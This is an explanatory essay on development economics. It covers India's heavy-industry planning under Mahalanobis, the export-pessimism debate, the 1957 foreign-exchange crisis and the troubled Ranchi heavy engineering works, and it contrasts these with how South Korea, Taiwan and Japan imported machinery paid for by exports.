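A country that can sell as much as it likes at the going price can turn anything it makes well into any machine it wants. Economists call this the "small country" assumption, because the country's sales are too small to affect world prices. Suppose that in the loom example, each 100 of looms weaves enough cloth to earn 20 of foreign currency a year, after paying for imported materials. If the country spends this money on more looms, it has almost 3,200 of looms after ten years. That is exactly the value of the machine tools it would have had if it had used them only to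 make more machine tools. In effect, exports let looms reproduce themselves. Even if the looms earned only half as much, the country would have about 1,700 of them after ten years, compared with 1,000 under either of the first two policies in the table. (As with the machine tools, people at home would have to do without the additional cloth during that time.)

Bhagwati and Chakravarty make a similar argument about equipment that cannot move between sectors. A closed economy with too many looms and too few lathes cannot turn one into the other, but a trading economy can export cloth and import lathes. They add that trade removes the problem completely only if the country can keep selling its exports at a constant price.

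Fixed export earnings are a reason to make more at home, but a country still has to choose which machines to make and which to import. Bhagwati criticised Sen and Raj for ignoring this choice. Suppose a loom and a machine tool cost the same abroad, but a country can make two looms with the resources it would need for one machine tool. It should make its own looms and spend its foreign currency on machine tools. A country that was relatively better at making machine tools should do the opposite.

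Komiya's 1959 criticism of Mahalanobis's four-sector model was that the same investment could have produced more income and more jobs. If planners had kept a third of investment in capital goods and put the rest into household industry and farming, Mahalanobis's own figures imply about 50 billion rupees of extra income instead of 29 billion, and 16 million jobs instead of 11 million. This criticism applies even without trade, but trade makes it stronger. If foreigners had bought some of the extra handwoven goods, India could have used the proceeds to import the factory goods it was not making.

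### Was export pessimism the real reason?

Bhagwati and Chakravarty doubt that India's planners chose heavy industry because they had concluded that exports could not grow. The planners did not give this reason in the 1956 plan, and they examined export prospects only briefly. India's trade position had been comfortable during the previous plan, and no one had measured how easily the country could turn consumer goods into machines, either at home or through trade. The two economists therefore think that export pessimism came close to being a justification invented afterwards. They suggest that Mahalanobis was impressed by Soviet ideas about industry and simply equated more investment with more machines made in India.

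This is a strong criticism of how the planners reached their decision, but they could still have been right about exports. India's export earnings did stagnate in the 1950s, and the exchange crisis of 1956–57 made the shortage of foreign currency hard to ignore. The argument depends on whether a different policy could have raised export earnings.

Some of India's policies clearly discouraged exports. Its currency was overvalued, which acts as a tax on exporters. If the official rate is 5 rupees to the dollar and importers would pay 8, an exporter who has to sell dollars at the official rate loses 3 rupees on each one. Some foreign firms that set up production in India also had contracts that barred their local partners from exporting, to protect the foreign firms' own sales in other countries. Raj wanted the government to ban such clauses, so he evidently did not attribute every limit on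 exports to world demand.

The government later tried to offset the overvalued currency by giving exporters import licences that they could sell at a profit. This could raise exports without raising the supply of foreign currency. In extreme cases an export was worth less on world markets than the materials used to make it, so the country lost money on each sale.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

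The main thing to measure is the price elasticity of demand for a country's exports, which is the percentage by which foreigners increase their purchases when the price falls by 1 percent. If it is 1, as Sen and Raj assumed, a lower price leaves export earnings unchanged. In the two-gap example, the country needs to earn 30 percent more from exports. It would have to ship about 34 percent more goods if the elasticity were 10 and 69 percent more if it were 2. If it were 1, no quantity would be enough.

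The elasticity of demand for a country's exports depends on its share of the world market. If its rivals keep selling the same amount, this elasticity equals the elasticity of world demand divided by the country's share. Suppose world demand for tea has an elasticity of 0.5. A country that sells half the world's tea then faces an elasticity of 1 and cannot earn more by selling more, while a country that sells 5 percent faces an elasticity of 10. If rivals sell less when the price falls, both figures are higher. A country can therefore be right to be pessimistic about its traditional exports but wrong to be pessimistic about new ones, because its share of those markets is tiny at first.

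Market shares can help separate weak world demand from bad policy. A country that keeps its share of a stagnant world market probably faces weak demand, while one that loses share of a growing market as its prices rise more likely has a problem at home. In *The Stagnation of Indian Exports, 1951–1961*, Cohen (1964) found that India lost market share in expanding markets because its prices rose relative to those of its competitors. Cohen connected this to policies that the government considered more important than promoting exports. But the finding does not prove that lower prices would have earned more foreign currency, because buyers can respond to a price cut by buying more and still spend less in total.

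A study by the economist Manmohan Singh, later India's prime minister, gives some support to both sides. According to Bhagwati and Chakravarty, he attributed the stagnation mostly to domestic policy, but thought that weak demand would have prevented a large increase in earnings anyway. According to *My review of Sukhamoy Chakravarty’s Development Planning 1987* (1987), Chakravarty doubted that importing the latest technology would quickly lead India to export-led growth, and warned of trade deficits during the transition and possible limits on foreign demand.

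India's devaluation of June 1966 was a poor test of whether making exports cheaper for foreigners increases sales. A second severe drought drove up the prices of farm goods and products made from them, and exports continued to stagnate. Many people concluded that the devaluation had failed. Bhagwati and Chakravarty objected that some comparisons covered only the twelve months before and after it, which gave exporters too little time to respond. They also thought that many Indian goods would have been too expensive to sell abroad without the devaluation.

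A better test is to compare countries that faced the same world markets under different policies. South Korea and Taiwan greatly increased their exports of manufactured goods from the 1960s, which is strong evidence that a poor country could do so. But they were much smaller than India, and their success does not show that all poor countries could have done the same at once. If all of them had exported more of the same goods, they would have driven down the prices they received.

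### When there is no outside seller

Exporting more would not help the world as a whole, or an industry that had outgrown all its suppliers. Even before then, the industry's orders would drive up the price of machines, so its foreign currency would buy less and less, even if it could sell any quantity of its own goods at a constant price.

A closed economy cannot trade cloth for lathes, so its looms no longer help it get more machines, but it can still use machine tools to make them. Growth then depends on how quickly it can use its machine tools and the industries that supply them to build more of both, and the elasticity of export demand no longer matters. Komiya's objection still applies because a closed economy can waste its machines as easily as an open one.

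## What happened when India put heavy industry first?

India followed Mahalanobis's model in its Second Five-Year Plan, which ran from April 1956 to March 1961, and kept the same strategy in the Third, which ran until March 1966. Capital goods output more than doubled during the Third Plan. But India first had to import the factories meant to replace imports, and within two years it had spent nearly two thirds of its foreign balances.

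### What the planners meant to build

The planners wanted to raise national income by 25 percent in five years and to increase investment from about 7 to 11 percent of national income, according to a press report from the time, India Before 91's *Second Five Year Plan Before Parliament* (1956). They allotted 48 billion rupees of public spending to the Plan. Industry and mining received 8.9 billion of this, or 18.5 percent, which Millennium Post's *Economic Planning Series* describes as a 400 percent increase on the previous plan. (The figure is not comparable with the 36 percent of investment that Mahalanobis counted as going to capital goods, because it leaves out private firms and includes spending that was not investment.)

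India's planners had other reasons for favouring heavy industry besides stagnant exports. In a passage that NPTEL, an Indian online-teaching programme, reproduces, they argued that India had large natural resources and could probably make steel at a relatively low cost. They wanted to judge an industry by the country's future needs as well as its immediate ones.

The government built three steelworks, with West German firms at Rourkela, the Soviet Union at Bhilai and British firms at Durgapur. Indian Construction News gave the planned yearly output as 770,000 tons of saleable steel at Bhilai and 790,000 tons at Durgapur. India's two large private steelmakers were to more than double their combined capacity.

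In 1958, the government founded the Heavy Engineering Corporation at Ranchi, in eastern India, to equip later steelworks without imports. The government already owned Hindustan Machine Tools, which it had set up with a Swiss partner at Bangalore in 1953. This company made smaller, general-purpose machine tools and added plants in 1963, 1965 and 1967, according to HMT Machine Tools' *Manufacturing Plant*. If everything had worked, the steelworks would have supplied steel to the machine builders, which would have supplied machines to new steelworks and to each other.

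### How a plan to save foreign currency used it up

A steelworks uses foreign currency to pay for furnaces, rolling mills and foreign engineers before it saves any by making steel that the country used to import. India started several such projects at once, while private firms were also ordering machinery abroad.

Reserves began to fall in April 1956, the month the Plan started, and dropped by 2.19 billion rupees in the next twelve months, even though the International Monetary Fund lent India 610 million. The Planning Commission's *Fall in Foreign Exchange Reserves* (1958) attributed the difficulty to rising imports. Exports slightly exceeded the 5.93 billion rupees that planners had assumed. So even if the planners were right that exports could not grow, they could not have foreseen the crisis from their export forecast.

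Food imports made the shortage worse. Time's *India the Flabby Giant* reported that drought had destroyed about 4 million tons of grain in 1957, and that India would have to import an extra 2 million tons for $100 million. Reserves were already falling by $16 million a week, so the extra grain would cost about as much as India was losing every six weeks.

In 1957 the government stopped issuing import licences for goods such as shaving blades and cut the quantities of more essential consumer goods. It was more generous with raw materials, spare parts and replacement machinery. These controls worked slowly because, as ThePrint explains, importers still held unused licences worth 4.35 billion rupees at the beginning of July. India's balances in London fell by 1.13 billion rupees between mid-June and September, compared with 0.64 billion in the previous three months. The economist B. R. Shenoy,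 an early critic of the Plan, calculated in *The Foreign Exchange Situation* (1958) that at the end of September 1957 India had payment commitments of 9.7 billion rupees and reserves of 3.53 billion, excluding gold. He acknowledged that export earnings would cover part of the bill.

The drain on India's foreign balances eventually slowed. In a 1958 statement held in the World Bank archive, India reported drawing 41 million rupees a week from its London balances in the first seven months of that year, down from 72 million in the same months of 1957. Foreign governments and lenders made up much of the difference. Planners had expected 8 billion rupees of foreign aid over five years and a fall of 2 billion in foreign balances. *Foreign Exchange Crisis and the Way Out* (Shroff 1962) reports that India received about 16 billion in aid, and that its balances still fell by 6 billion, from 7.46 billion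 to 1.40 billion. The Plan therefore used more than twice as much foreign exchange from these two sources as planners had expected. Shroff was hostile to the strategy, but his figure for the opening balance agrees with the Planning Commission's.

Foreign aid limited what the Plan could show about the Feldman–Mahalanobis model, in which people make room for investment by consuming less than they produce. Domestic saving barely rose, from 9.1 percent of national product in the year before the Plan to 9.2 percent in its last year, according to *An Overview* (Bhagwati and Srinivasan, 1975). Over the same period, foreign aid rose from 0.4 to 3.0 percent of national product, which was about a third of domestic saving in the last year. Nearly half of that year's aid was American farm produce, mostly grain.

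People disagreed about whether heavy industry had caused the crisis. The Planning Commission mainly blamed the attempt to carry out the Plan, while Shenoy replied that a development programme need not lead to an exchange crisis. Any large rise in investment would have increased machinery imports, and Bhagwati and Srinivasan trace the crisis to an excessive expansion of investment in the Plan's first year. But the kind of investment mattered too. In the previous section's two-gap example, foreign currency worth 30 allowed investment of 75 when imported machines made up 40 percent of investment. If heavy industry raises that share to 60 percent, the same currency allows only 50, and the savings on imports come years later.

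In his 1957–58 budget speech, the finance minister sensibly gave top priority to schemes that would increase exports or reduce imports without using much foreign currency in the near future. The Ranchi works did not meet this condition, but it came with foreign credit.

### From a Soviet design to a fifth of capacity

In January 1957 Soviet and British teams gave the Indian government conflicting advice about how to make heavy machinery. The Soviet experts thought a plant would be uneconomic below 45,000 tonnes of machinery a year and preferred one of 80,000 tonnes. The British wanted smaller plants in different parts of the country. An Indian committee led by a director of the Tata group preferred the British proposal, but the government chose the Soviet one, with Soviet credit and a first stage of 45,000 tonnes a year.

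According to *Heavy Engineering Corporation Limited* (1972), a report by Parliament's Committee on Public Undertakings, Soviet engineers delivered the detailed design in June 1959, and India signed the contract for the equipment in March 1960. A month later the government decided to build all 80,000 tonnes at once. Auditors who examined the ministry's papers found that the government had done so because the Soviet Union had offered another loan, and that nobody had made a new study of demand. The ministry replied that its original study already justified the larger size.

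The machine-building plant was one of three at Ranchi. A foundry and forge, which the Czechoslovak firm Technoexport designed and equipped, was to supply it with large metal parts. A third plant, also Czechoslovak, was to use the foundry's castings to make up to 278 heavy machine tools a year. Together the three plants formed a small version of the loop in Lowe's model, with machine tools and heavy machinery made side by side.

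The foundry's design called for welded steel frames, but Indian firms had little capacity to make them, so the builders used riveted frames, which need more steel. They also had to substitute the nearest sizes of steel that Indian mills rolled. Partly for these reasons, the foundry took almost a third more fabricated steel than its designers had estimated. Meanwhile, spare parts worth 23 million rupees arrived before their machines and rusted in storage.

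The estimated cost of the whole complex rose from 1.33 billion to 2.12 billion rupees. Much of the increase came from items the original estimates had omitted, such as customs duty, foreign experts and the training of Indian engineers abroad. Had they included these, the increase would have been about 17 percent, part of it due to the devaluation of the rupee.

The machine-building plant began production in November 1963. In the financial year 1970–71 it made about 16,000 tonnes of machinery, a fifth of its rated capacity, and 5,000 tonnes of steel structures. Soviet specialists had predicted in 1965 that it could make 40,500 tonnes by then, and a government bureau raised the prediction to 78,700 tonnes in 1967. The machine-tool plant did worse, making 18 machines that year instead of 278.

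Part of the trouble was that the plants depended on each other. In 1970–71 the foundry produced 5,300 tonnes of steel castings instead of the planned 8,600. The other two plants had to wait for parts, which reduced their output of machinery and machine tools. They could not easily buy the parts elsewhere because few Indian foundries made intricate castings.

The works also lacked customers. In 1965 a deputy minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that 65,000 of the 80,000 tonnes would be equipment for steelworks. Ranchi therefore needed the government to keep ordering new steelworks. In January 1969 the ministry urged planners to bring forward the expansion of Bokaro, a fourth state steelworks, to keep Ranchi busy. Customers ordered only 25 machine tools in 1970–71, which suggests that more castings would not have brought the machine-tool plant to full capacity.

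Ranchi was also badly run. Managers told the committee about strikes, riots, breakdowns, low labour efficiency and a general fear of making mistakes. The ministry's most senior official said the works had started using time clocks to record workers' hours only about six months earlier. In a 1968 Lok Sabha debate about bringing in Soviet specialists to raise output, one member called the corporation "a very sick child". Some of the largest machines never carried even half the weight they could handle, because the orders were for smaller equipment.

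In the loom example, a country that bought machine tools took 10 years to catch up with one that imported looms. If the machine tools ran at a fifth of capacity, it would take 50 years. Low output can therefore make importing machines the better choice, even where the argument for making them at home is sound in theory.

Ranchi did make useful equipment. UNIDO credits it with a large contribution to the steelworks at Bokaro and Bhilai, and it later forged parts for nuclear submarines. The Ministry of Heavy Industries' *Heavy Engineering Corporation Limited* lists more than 900 machine tools among all the equipment the corporation has supplied. At its original rated capacity, the machine-tool plant would have made that many in a little over three years.

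### What the two Plans achieved

The government narrowly missed the Second Plan's target for national income and missed the Third Plan's by a wide margin. The results below come from Bhagwati and Srinivasan's figures.

| | Second Plan, 1956–61 | Third Plan, 1961–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned growth of national income | 4.6% a year (25% in all) | over 5% a year |
| Actual growth of national income | 4.0% a year (22% in all) | 2.6% a year (14% in all) |
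| Total rise in income per person | 10% | 2% |
| Growth of industrial output | about 7.5% a year | about 8% a year |
| Domestic saving in final year, as share of national product | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Foreign aid in final year, as share of national product | 3.0% | 3.7% |

The Third Plan's result depends heavily on its last year. National income grew by 4.6 percent a year over the first four years, faster than in the Second Plan, and then fell by 5 percent in the drought of 1965–66.

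Industrial growth closely matched the planners' priorities. Between 1960 and 1965, output rose by 144 percent for capital goods, 40 percent for intermediate goods and 28 percent for consumer goods. Capital-goods industries accounted for about an eighth of industrial output in 1960 but nearly a third of its growth over the next five years.

Capital-goods output therefore grew by almost 20 percent a year. With the value of 0.11 that Mahalanobis measured for βk, a closed economy could not have sustained more than 11 percent, even if it had used every new capital good to make more capital goods. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of industries, but it suggests that imports let India build its capital-goods industry faster than it could have using only machines made in India. Soviet, Czechoslovak, German and British factories made much of the equipment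 for the new plants.

The growth stopped when investment slackened. In the industrial recession that followed the droughts of 1965–67, output of capital goods fell by 16 percent in two years, and in 1972 it was still slightly below its 1965 level. Output of consumer goods rose by 32 percent between 1965 and 1972. The Feldman–Mahalanobis model has no such slump because it assumes that all capital goods are used. In India, a plant built to equip steelworks stood partly idle when there were no orders for new steelworks, and it could not switch to making bicycles.

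India came to make more of its own machines. The economist Padma Desai, whose measurements Bhagwati and Srinivasan summarise, found that between 1951 and 1963 home production replaced imports mainly in capital goods, and most strongly during the Second Plan. But factories still needed imported materials and parts to keep running, so making more machines at home did not necessarily make the country less dependent on imports. By 1968–69 machinery and equipment made up only 10 percent of India's imports, while components, spare parts, metals and other materials for existing production made up 63 percent. These figures exaggerate the shift away from machinery imports, because the recession had reduced purchases of machinery.

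### Did India run short of food before it ran short of machines?

C. N. Vakil and P. R. Brahmananda, economists in Bombay, argued in *Planning for an Expanding Economy* (1956) that the planners had misidentified what was scarce. They agreed with Mahalanobis that millions of villagers had too little work, but they thought a shortage of wage goods, such as food and cloth, kept these people from building roads, canals and factories.

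Vakil and Brahmananda doubted that a villager who left to work on a dam could be fed with the food he had been eating at home, because his relatives were hungry and would eat much of it. Suppose that each worker who moves needs an additional 80 rupees' worth of food and cloth a year. If investment in wells and fertilizer yields 8 million rupees of extra food a year, 100,000 people can leave to build things. If the government spends the money on a steelworks instead, they must stay in the villages, or else food prices rise until other people eat less. Dobb's version of Lowe's model has the same limit.

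Mahalanobis's own coefficients partly supported this criticism, since they implied that a rupee invested in farming and household industry was far more productive than a rupee invested in capital goods. But he had not forgotten the problem, as his scheme also relied on those sectors for consumer goods. The planners also had reason to think that food supplies were improving. The Plan's chapter on agriculture, reproduced in Tamil Nadu Agricultural University's *2nd Five Year Plan*, credited several years of rising farm output with ending inflation and preparing the way for faster development.

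During the Second Plan, wholesale food prices rose by 39 percent and prices of manufactured goods by 24 percent. In the late 1950s the government began selling grain cheaply through fair-price shops and signed another agreement for American grain. Scroll.in reports that inflation also raised the cost of industrial projects, and that the Planning Commission had to lower its physical targets because it could not find more money. A shortage of food was now limiting the construction of factories, which is close to what Vakil and Brahmananda had warned about.

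The price figures are less decisive than they look, because food was unusually cheap just before the Second Plan. Between 1950–51 and 1965–66, food prices rose only slightly more than manufactured prices, by 50 percent compared with 44 percent. Farm output grew by 3.2 percent a year up to 1964–65, while the population grew by roughly 2 percent. India was producing more food per person, but probably not enough to feed a growing industrial workforce as well.

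Two droughts then strained the economy more severely. Food prices rose by another 44 percent in the two years after 1965–66, four times as much as the prices of manufactured goods. By then India relied on American grain, which made up most of the farm aid it received.

Vakil and Brahmananda were right that food could limit investment, but following their priorities might not have removed the limit. Until the mid-1960s, half the growth in farm output came from cultivating more land. High-yielding seeds began to spread only after 1965, and they mostly helped wheat. More money for farms in 1956 could have bought wells and fertilizer, but not those seeds. It is therefore hard to estimate how much more food an earlier farm programme would have produced, or how many factories India would have had to give up for it.

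### Heavy industry or the licence system?

India's economy grew 4 percent a year under the Second Plan. The usual estimates put growth under British rule in the first half of the twentieth century at around 1 percent a year, barely ahead of population. Defenders of the strategy cite this improvement, but it is stronger evidence for independence and public investement than for favouring heavy industry over consumer goods such as textiles. Colonial India had no national investment programme, and many countries grew faster after 1945 than before it.

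The policy's defenders also argue that people who learned to cast, forge and machine large parts could use those skills in industries that did not yet exist. Some evidence supports this. Engineering goods, chemicals and related products grew to more than a tenth of India's exports during the 1960s, and the engineers at Ranchi went on to make magnet parts for a particle accelerator. But these examples leave out what the products cost, and people can also learn these skills in a factory that runs at a profit.

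India's choice of what to invest in was separate from the way its government controlled investment and imports, but many critics combine the two policies when they blame the whole record on the closed-economy strategy. Under the licensing system that developed with the Second Plan, a large firm that wanted to expand generally needed one licence for the new capacity and another to import equipment for it. The rules could stop the firm from adding a single machine to remove a bottleneck, or from changing products when demand changed. Officials also checked whether any Indian firm made an item before they allowed it to be imported.

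These checks guaranteed customers to Indian machine builders even if their machines were expensive or poor. If protection makes machines cost 25 percent more, the same savings buy a fifth fewer of them. In the model, each rupee invested then adds less output in every industry that uses the machines. Bhagwati and Srinivasan conclude that industrial and import licensing did disproportionately more damage together than either would have done alone. They also find that relaxing industrial licensing in the late 1960s made little difference while import licensing stayed in place, which suggests that the import controls did much of the harm.

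Licensing does not explain everything that went wrong, though. It was not why the government built the Ranchi plant in one stage instead of two when the Soviet Union offered another loan, or why it built a foundry too late for the factories that needed its castings. The foreign exchange crisis of 1957 began when import controls were still fairly light. And the slump in capital goods after 1965 would have hurt any industry that depended mainly on the government's next investment programme for orders.

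The investment pattern also encouraged the controls, because it created a large need for foreign machinery and so contributed to the crisis that led officials to ration foreign currency in detail. But the government could have responded in other ways, such as devaluing the rupee sooner. The 1991 Project's *The 1966 Devaluation* reports that the Reserve Bank, India's central bank, rejected devaluation in an internal study in June 1962, partly because of the prevailing belief that foreigners would not buy more Indian goods at lower prices. It also reports that in February 1965 foreign reserves fell to their lowest level since independence.

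World exports rose by 79 percent between 1956 and 1965, while India's rose by 30 percent. If India had kept its 1956 share of world exports, it would have earned about $640 million more in 1965, equal to roughly two fifths of the aid it was receiving. It could hardly have earned that money from tea and jute alone. It would have needed new exports, which the licensing system made harder for firms to develop.

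The evidence counts more strongly against building very large plants ahead of demand, and then protecting them from the consequences, than against building heavy industry at all. It does not show that India should have built none. India might have gained more from smaller machine works, like those the British mission proposed, if their customers had been free to buy abroad. No one can know how that alternative would have turned out, but the Indian committee that compared the proposals in 1957, before the money was spent, preferred it.

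India still imports most of its machine tools. Domestic production equaled about 45 percent of consumption in 1996, according to Business Standard's *Machine Tools Sector Shows 26% Growth*. In 2010–11 it was 41 billion rupees against consumption of 117 billion, or 35 percent, according to figures in Eximguru's *Tools makers shift to import*. The most recent estimate is in *印度工具機產業概況* (July 2026), an industry overview by Taiwan's economic office in India. It cites the Indian manufacturers' association's estimate that Indian makers can meet 40 to 45 percent of demand.

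India has more than 1,000 makers of machine tools and parts, but 20 to 30 large firms produce over 70 percent of the output. Most of the others make simpler machines, special fixtures and components. Makers of cars, electric vehicles and aircraft parts want fast, precise, computer-controlled machines, and suppliers from Japan, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and China compete to sell them.

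## How did Japan, South Korea and Taiwan get their machines?

While India was building factories to make heavy machinery, South Korea and Taiwan bought much of theirs abroad and paid for it with exports such as cloth, clothing and plywood. Japan had started in a similar way in the nineteenth century, selling raw silk and buying British spinning machines. *Governing the Market* (Wade, 1990) ranks countries by income per person. Between 1962 and 1986, Japan rose from 30th to 11th, Taiwan from 85th to 38th and South Korea from 99th to 44th.

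### Trading cloth for machines

A country gains by trading cloth or food for machines if machines are relatively expensive at home. Lee (1994), in *Capital Goods Imports and Long-Run Growth*, compared prices in 60 countries in 1980. In the twelve poorest, machinery and other durable equipment cost 49 percent more than in the United States, while food cost only 6 percent more. In the six richest, machinery cost 16 percent less than in the United States and food 9 percent less. A machine was therefore worth about 50 percent more food in the poorest countries than in the richest. (Some of this gap comes from tariffs and freight, which raise the price of imported machines in poor countries, so removing it would take more than a willingness to trade.)

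Both governments made this exchange easier for exporters. From 1956 Taiwan let manufacturers keep up to 80 percent of the foreign currency they earned and spend it on their own imports, according to Rodrik's *Getting interventions right* (1995). After 1958 they could keep all of it for most goods. In the early 1960s South Korea abolished tariffs on imported materials and capital goods used to make exports, as Connolly and Yi describe. Indian firms, by contrast, needed import licences for their equipment.

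South Korea's imports of capital goods were between 2 and 4 percent of GDP from 1960 to 1966, then rose to about 7 percent in 1967 and more than 9 percent in 1968. Total investment, including buildings and roads, was still below the 30 percent of GDP that it reached in 1980, so imported machinery and vehicles made up at least three tenths of all investment in 1968. *Equipment Investment and Economic Growth* (De Long and Summers, 1990) reports that machinery averaged 28 percent of investment in the countries it covers, which suggests that South Korea was importing most of its new equipment. This estimate is rough, because import figures include vehicles and spare parts and the sources value investment differently. Importing that much would not have been unusual. Colombia imported 80 percent of its equipment, and even the United States imported about 30 percent.

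Taiwan's imports also rose and fell with its investment. In both countries, machinery and transport equipment accounted for most of the growth in imports relative to GDP after the mid-1960s.

### Why a few exports were enough

A country does not know in advance which goods it can make profitably. Hausmann and Rodrik (2002), in *Economic Development as Self-Discovery*, point out that the first firm to try a product bears the cost of finding out, while its competitors can copy it if it succeeds. In their model, firms therefore try too few new products at first, and the economy later spreads its resources over too many of the ones they tried. They recommend that governments encourage firms to experiment and later concentrate production on fewer products.

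South Korea's early export subsidies varied in practice from product to product. Exporters could import more duty-free materials than they needed and sell the surplus at home. In 1968 this privilege was worth 4.6 percent of the value of exports on average, but between 17 and 21 percent for some fabrics and footwear.

By the early 1990s South Korean shipyards had a quarter of the world market. Three firms built 93 percent of the country's ships, and Hyundai built a tenth of the world's new tonnage. Victor Norman, who cited these figures in a comment published with Rodrik's paper, argued that yards of this size could never have developed on domestic demand alone. South Korea could make ships in very large numbers and buy most other machines abroad, which a small closed economy could not do.

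### Do imported machines make countries grow faster?

Most countries have to import equipment because so few make it. Eaton and Kortum (2001) note in *Trade in capital goods* that the few advanced countries that do most of the world's innovation are also the main exporters of capital goods. In Mutreja's sample, seven countries made 78 percent of the world's equipment. Poorer countries tended to import a larger share of theirs, but the correlation with income was weak.

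Eaton and Kortum used data on equipment production and on trade between pairs of countries to estimate how much trade barriers raise equipment prices. They attribute about a quarter of the differences in productivity between countries to the relative price of equipment, and about half of that quarter, or an eighth of the total, to trade barriers. But their model assumes that cheaper equipment makes a country more productive, so it can estimate the size of that effect but cannot show that the effect exists.

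Lee tested the effect on growth more directly, using data from 89 countries between 1960 and 1985. He compared growth in income per person with the ratio of imported to domestic capital goods, allowing for initial income, schooling, population growth and total investment. Countries with a ratio 0.1 higher grew 0.3 percentage points a year faster. A country that spends $20 of every $100 of investment on imported capital goods has a ratio of 0.25, and spending about $26 instead would raise the ratio by 0.1. Total imports as a share of GDP made no difference once he included this ratio, which suggests that importing machines mattered more than trade in general.

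But Lee's measure is crude. He counted machinery exports from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, as imported capital goods and all other investment as home-made. Home-made investment therefore includes buildings and any machines from the Soviet bloc. By this method, the Soviet and Czechoslovak equipment at Ranchi would count as Indian-made.

Fast growth may also lead countries to import more machines. To deal with this, Lee used only the differences in the import ratio that he could predict from a country's land area, its distance from trading partners and its tariffs. The estimated effect more than doubled, to 0.7 percentage points. But this method is valid only if these three factors affect growth only through machinery imports, which seems unlikely. A remote country with high tariffs has less trade of every kind, so the larger estimate may include other benefits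 of trade.

The benefit appeared only among the 68 countries outside the OECD. Among the 21 OECD members in the sample, those that imported more of their capital goods grew more slowly. Japan may partly explain this, since it grew very quickly while making most of its own machines.

### Does it matter who makes the machines?

De Long and Summers studied how much machinery countries installed, regardless of where it came from. Among 25 relatively rich countries, each additional percentage point of GDP invested in machinery between 1960 and 1985 was associated with output per worker growing about a third of a percentage point faster per year. In a larger sample of 61 countries, it was slightly over a quarter of a point. Other investment, such as buildings and vehicles, had a much weaker connection with growth. Japan's output per worker grew 2.2 points a year faster than they would otherwise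 have predicted for a country in its position, and its high investment in machinery accounted for more than four fifths of the difference.

The two economists gave several reasons to think machinery caused the growth. Countries invested heavily in machinery when output per worker was rising quickly, but not when the workforce was growing quickly. If growth simply led firms to order more machines, both kinds of growth should have raised investment. Machines were also cheaper in the fast-growing countries, whereas strong demand should have made them more expensive.

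The argument from prices is weaker for a small importer, whose orders hardly affect world prices. But its extra demand would leave prices unchanged, not lower them, so cheap machines suggest some other cause, such as low tariffs or a productive domestic industry. Either could have raised growth by making investment cheaper. Either could also have come with other good policies that raised growth.

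The results for the richer countries depend heavily on a comparison between East Asia and Latin America. When De Long and Summers allowed for average differences between continents, the estimated effect in that sample fell from 0.34 to about 0.05, though it hardly changed in the larger sample. *Reassessing the Social Returns to Equipment Investment* criticises De Long and Summers' claim that machinery benefits the economy by more than standard growth theory allows, because they never tested the standard theory formally and their informal case against it fails reasonable checks. Temple and Voth (1998) add that the results may mislead if they ignore industrialisation. A country whose workers are moving from farms to factories will probably buy a lot of machinery and grow quickly, even if the move itself causes much of the growth.

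De Long and Summers (1992) later found that growth depended on equipment as much in rich countries as in newly industrialising ones. This is compatible with Lee's finding that only poorer countries gained from importing equipment, because many rich countries can make machines as cheaply as they can import them.

Trade may affect how much a country gains from its machines as well as how many it can afford. Among 32 developing countries, those the World Bank rated most open to trade gained the most from extra investment in machinery, and the least open gained nothing. India's experience fits this result, but the World Bank's analysts already knew which countries had grown quickly when they assigned the ratings.

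### Did exports or investment come first?

The usual explanation of growth in South Korea and Taiwan starts with exports. Around 1960 both governments devalued their currencies and subsidized exporters. This made exporting profitable, and the profits paid for investment.

Rodrik thinks investment came first. In 1964–65, as South Korea's export boom began, exporting was less profitable than it had been in 1959–60, even counting subsidies. Taiwan's exports surged in 1963–64 while its currency was rising by about 10 percent in real terms, which should have discouraged them. Around 1960, exports were less than 5 percent of South Korea's GDP, too little to account for much of its early growth. In both countries, investment rose from about 10 percent of GDP in the late 1950s to 30 percent in 1980.

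His explanation is that governments made investment more profitable. South Korea nationalised its banks and lent to favoured firms, often at interest rates below inflation. Taiwan cut the top rate of business tax from 32.5 to 18 percent in 1960, and in 1965 exempted certain industries from import duties on plant equipment.

The governments also arranged investments that would be profitable only if several firms made them together. Taiwan had four private companies that made PVC, a plastic, from an imported intermediate material. They could have made this material more cheaply from a state oil company's ethylene, but that required a new plant and enough buyers. The government made the four firms join the oil company and another state firm in a joint venture. Rodrik believes such coordination was especially valuable because South Korea and Taiwan had well-educated workers but little capital.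 Education alone was not enough, since the Philippines and Sri Lanka had similar advantages in schooling and grew by less than 2 percent a year per person.

An invented example shows how a rise in investment can increase exports. A country produces 100 a year, consumes 90, spends 8 on buildings and exports 2 to pay for 2 of machinery. Its firms then decide to invest 25 instead of 10, including 10 of machinery. Consumption has to fall to 75, which frees workers to put up buildings worth 15 and leaves 10 of cloth to export. Exports rise from 2 to 10 percent of output, although the price of cloth has not changed. (In South Korea and Taiwan, output grew so fast that people could save a larger share of their income and still consume more.)

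In a closed economy, the same decision would fail at first, because factories that make 2 of machinery cannot suddenly make 10.

Norman objected that the dates do not fit Rodrik's account. South Korea's exports rose from about 2 percent of GDP in the early 1960s to 6 percent in 1965, but its imports of capital goods did not rise sharply until 1967. If exports had risen to pay for machines, policy-makers would have needed remarkable foresight. He thought exports mattered because they gave firms a large enough market to produce efficiently.

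This objection is fair, but it does not settle the question. American aid, which had been the main source of foreign currency for both countries, was about to shrink. Some of the first additional exports may have replaced that aid, and later ones may have paid for more machines. Rodrik himself thinks the investment boom would probably not have happened without the growth in exports. So the two accounts differ more on what started the growth than on how the countries got their machines.

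Much of the growth came from adding capital. According to the economist Alwyn Young's calculations, cited by Rodrik, growth not explained by additional workers, skills and capital was 1.2 percent a year in South Korea and 1.8 percent in Taiwan between 1966 and 1990. Several Latin American countries had done about as well by this measure in earlier decades. Soviet and Indian planners had good reason to concentrate on capital, but South Korea and Taiwan could accumulate it quickly without making most of the machines themselves.

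State ownership does not explain the contrast with India either. In 1966–69, state firms produced 13.6 percent of Taiwan's GDP, about twice their share in India, and they accounted for a similar share of investment in both countries.

### From buying machines to making them

Japan's textile industry went from buying machines to selling the technology in less than fifty years. The Osaka Spinning Company opened in 1883 with machinery from Platt Brothers of Oldham, England. In 1929 Platt Brothers bought the rights to an automatic loom that Sakichi Toyoda had developed in Japan. By 1982 Japan had overtaken the United States as the largest producer of machine tools. De Long and Summers cite economic historians who attribute Japan's unusually low equipment prices to technical progress in its own capital-goods industry.

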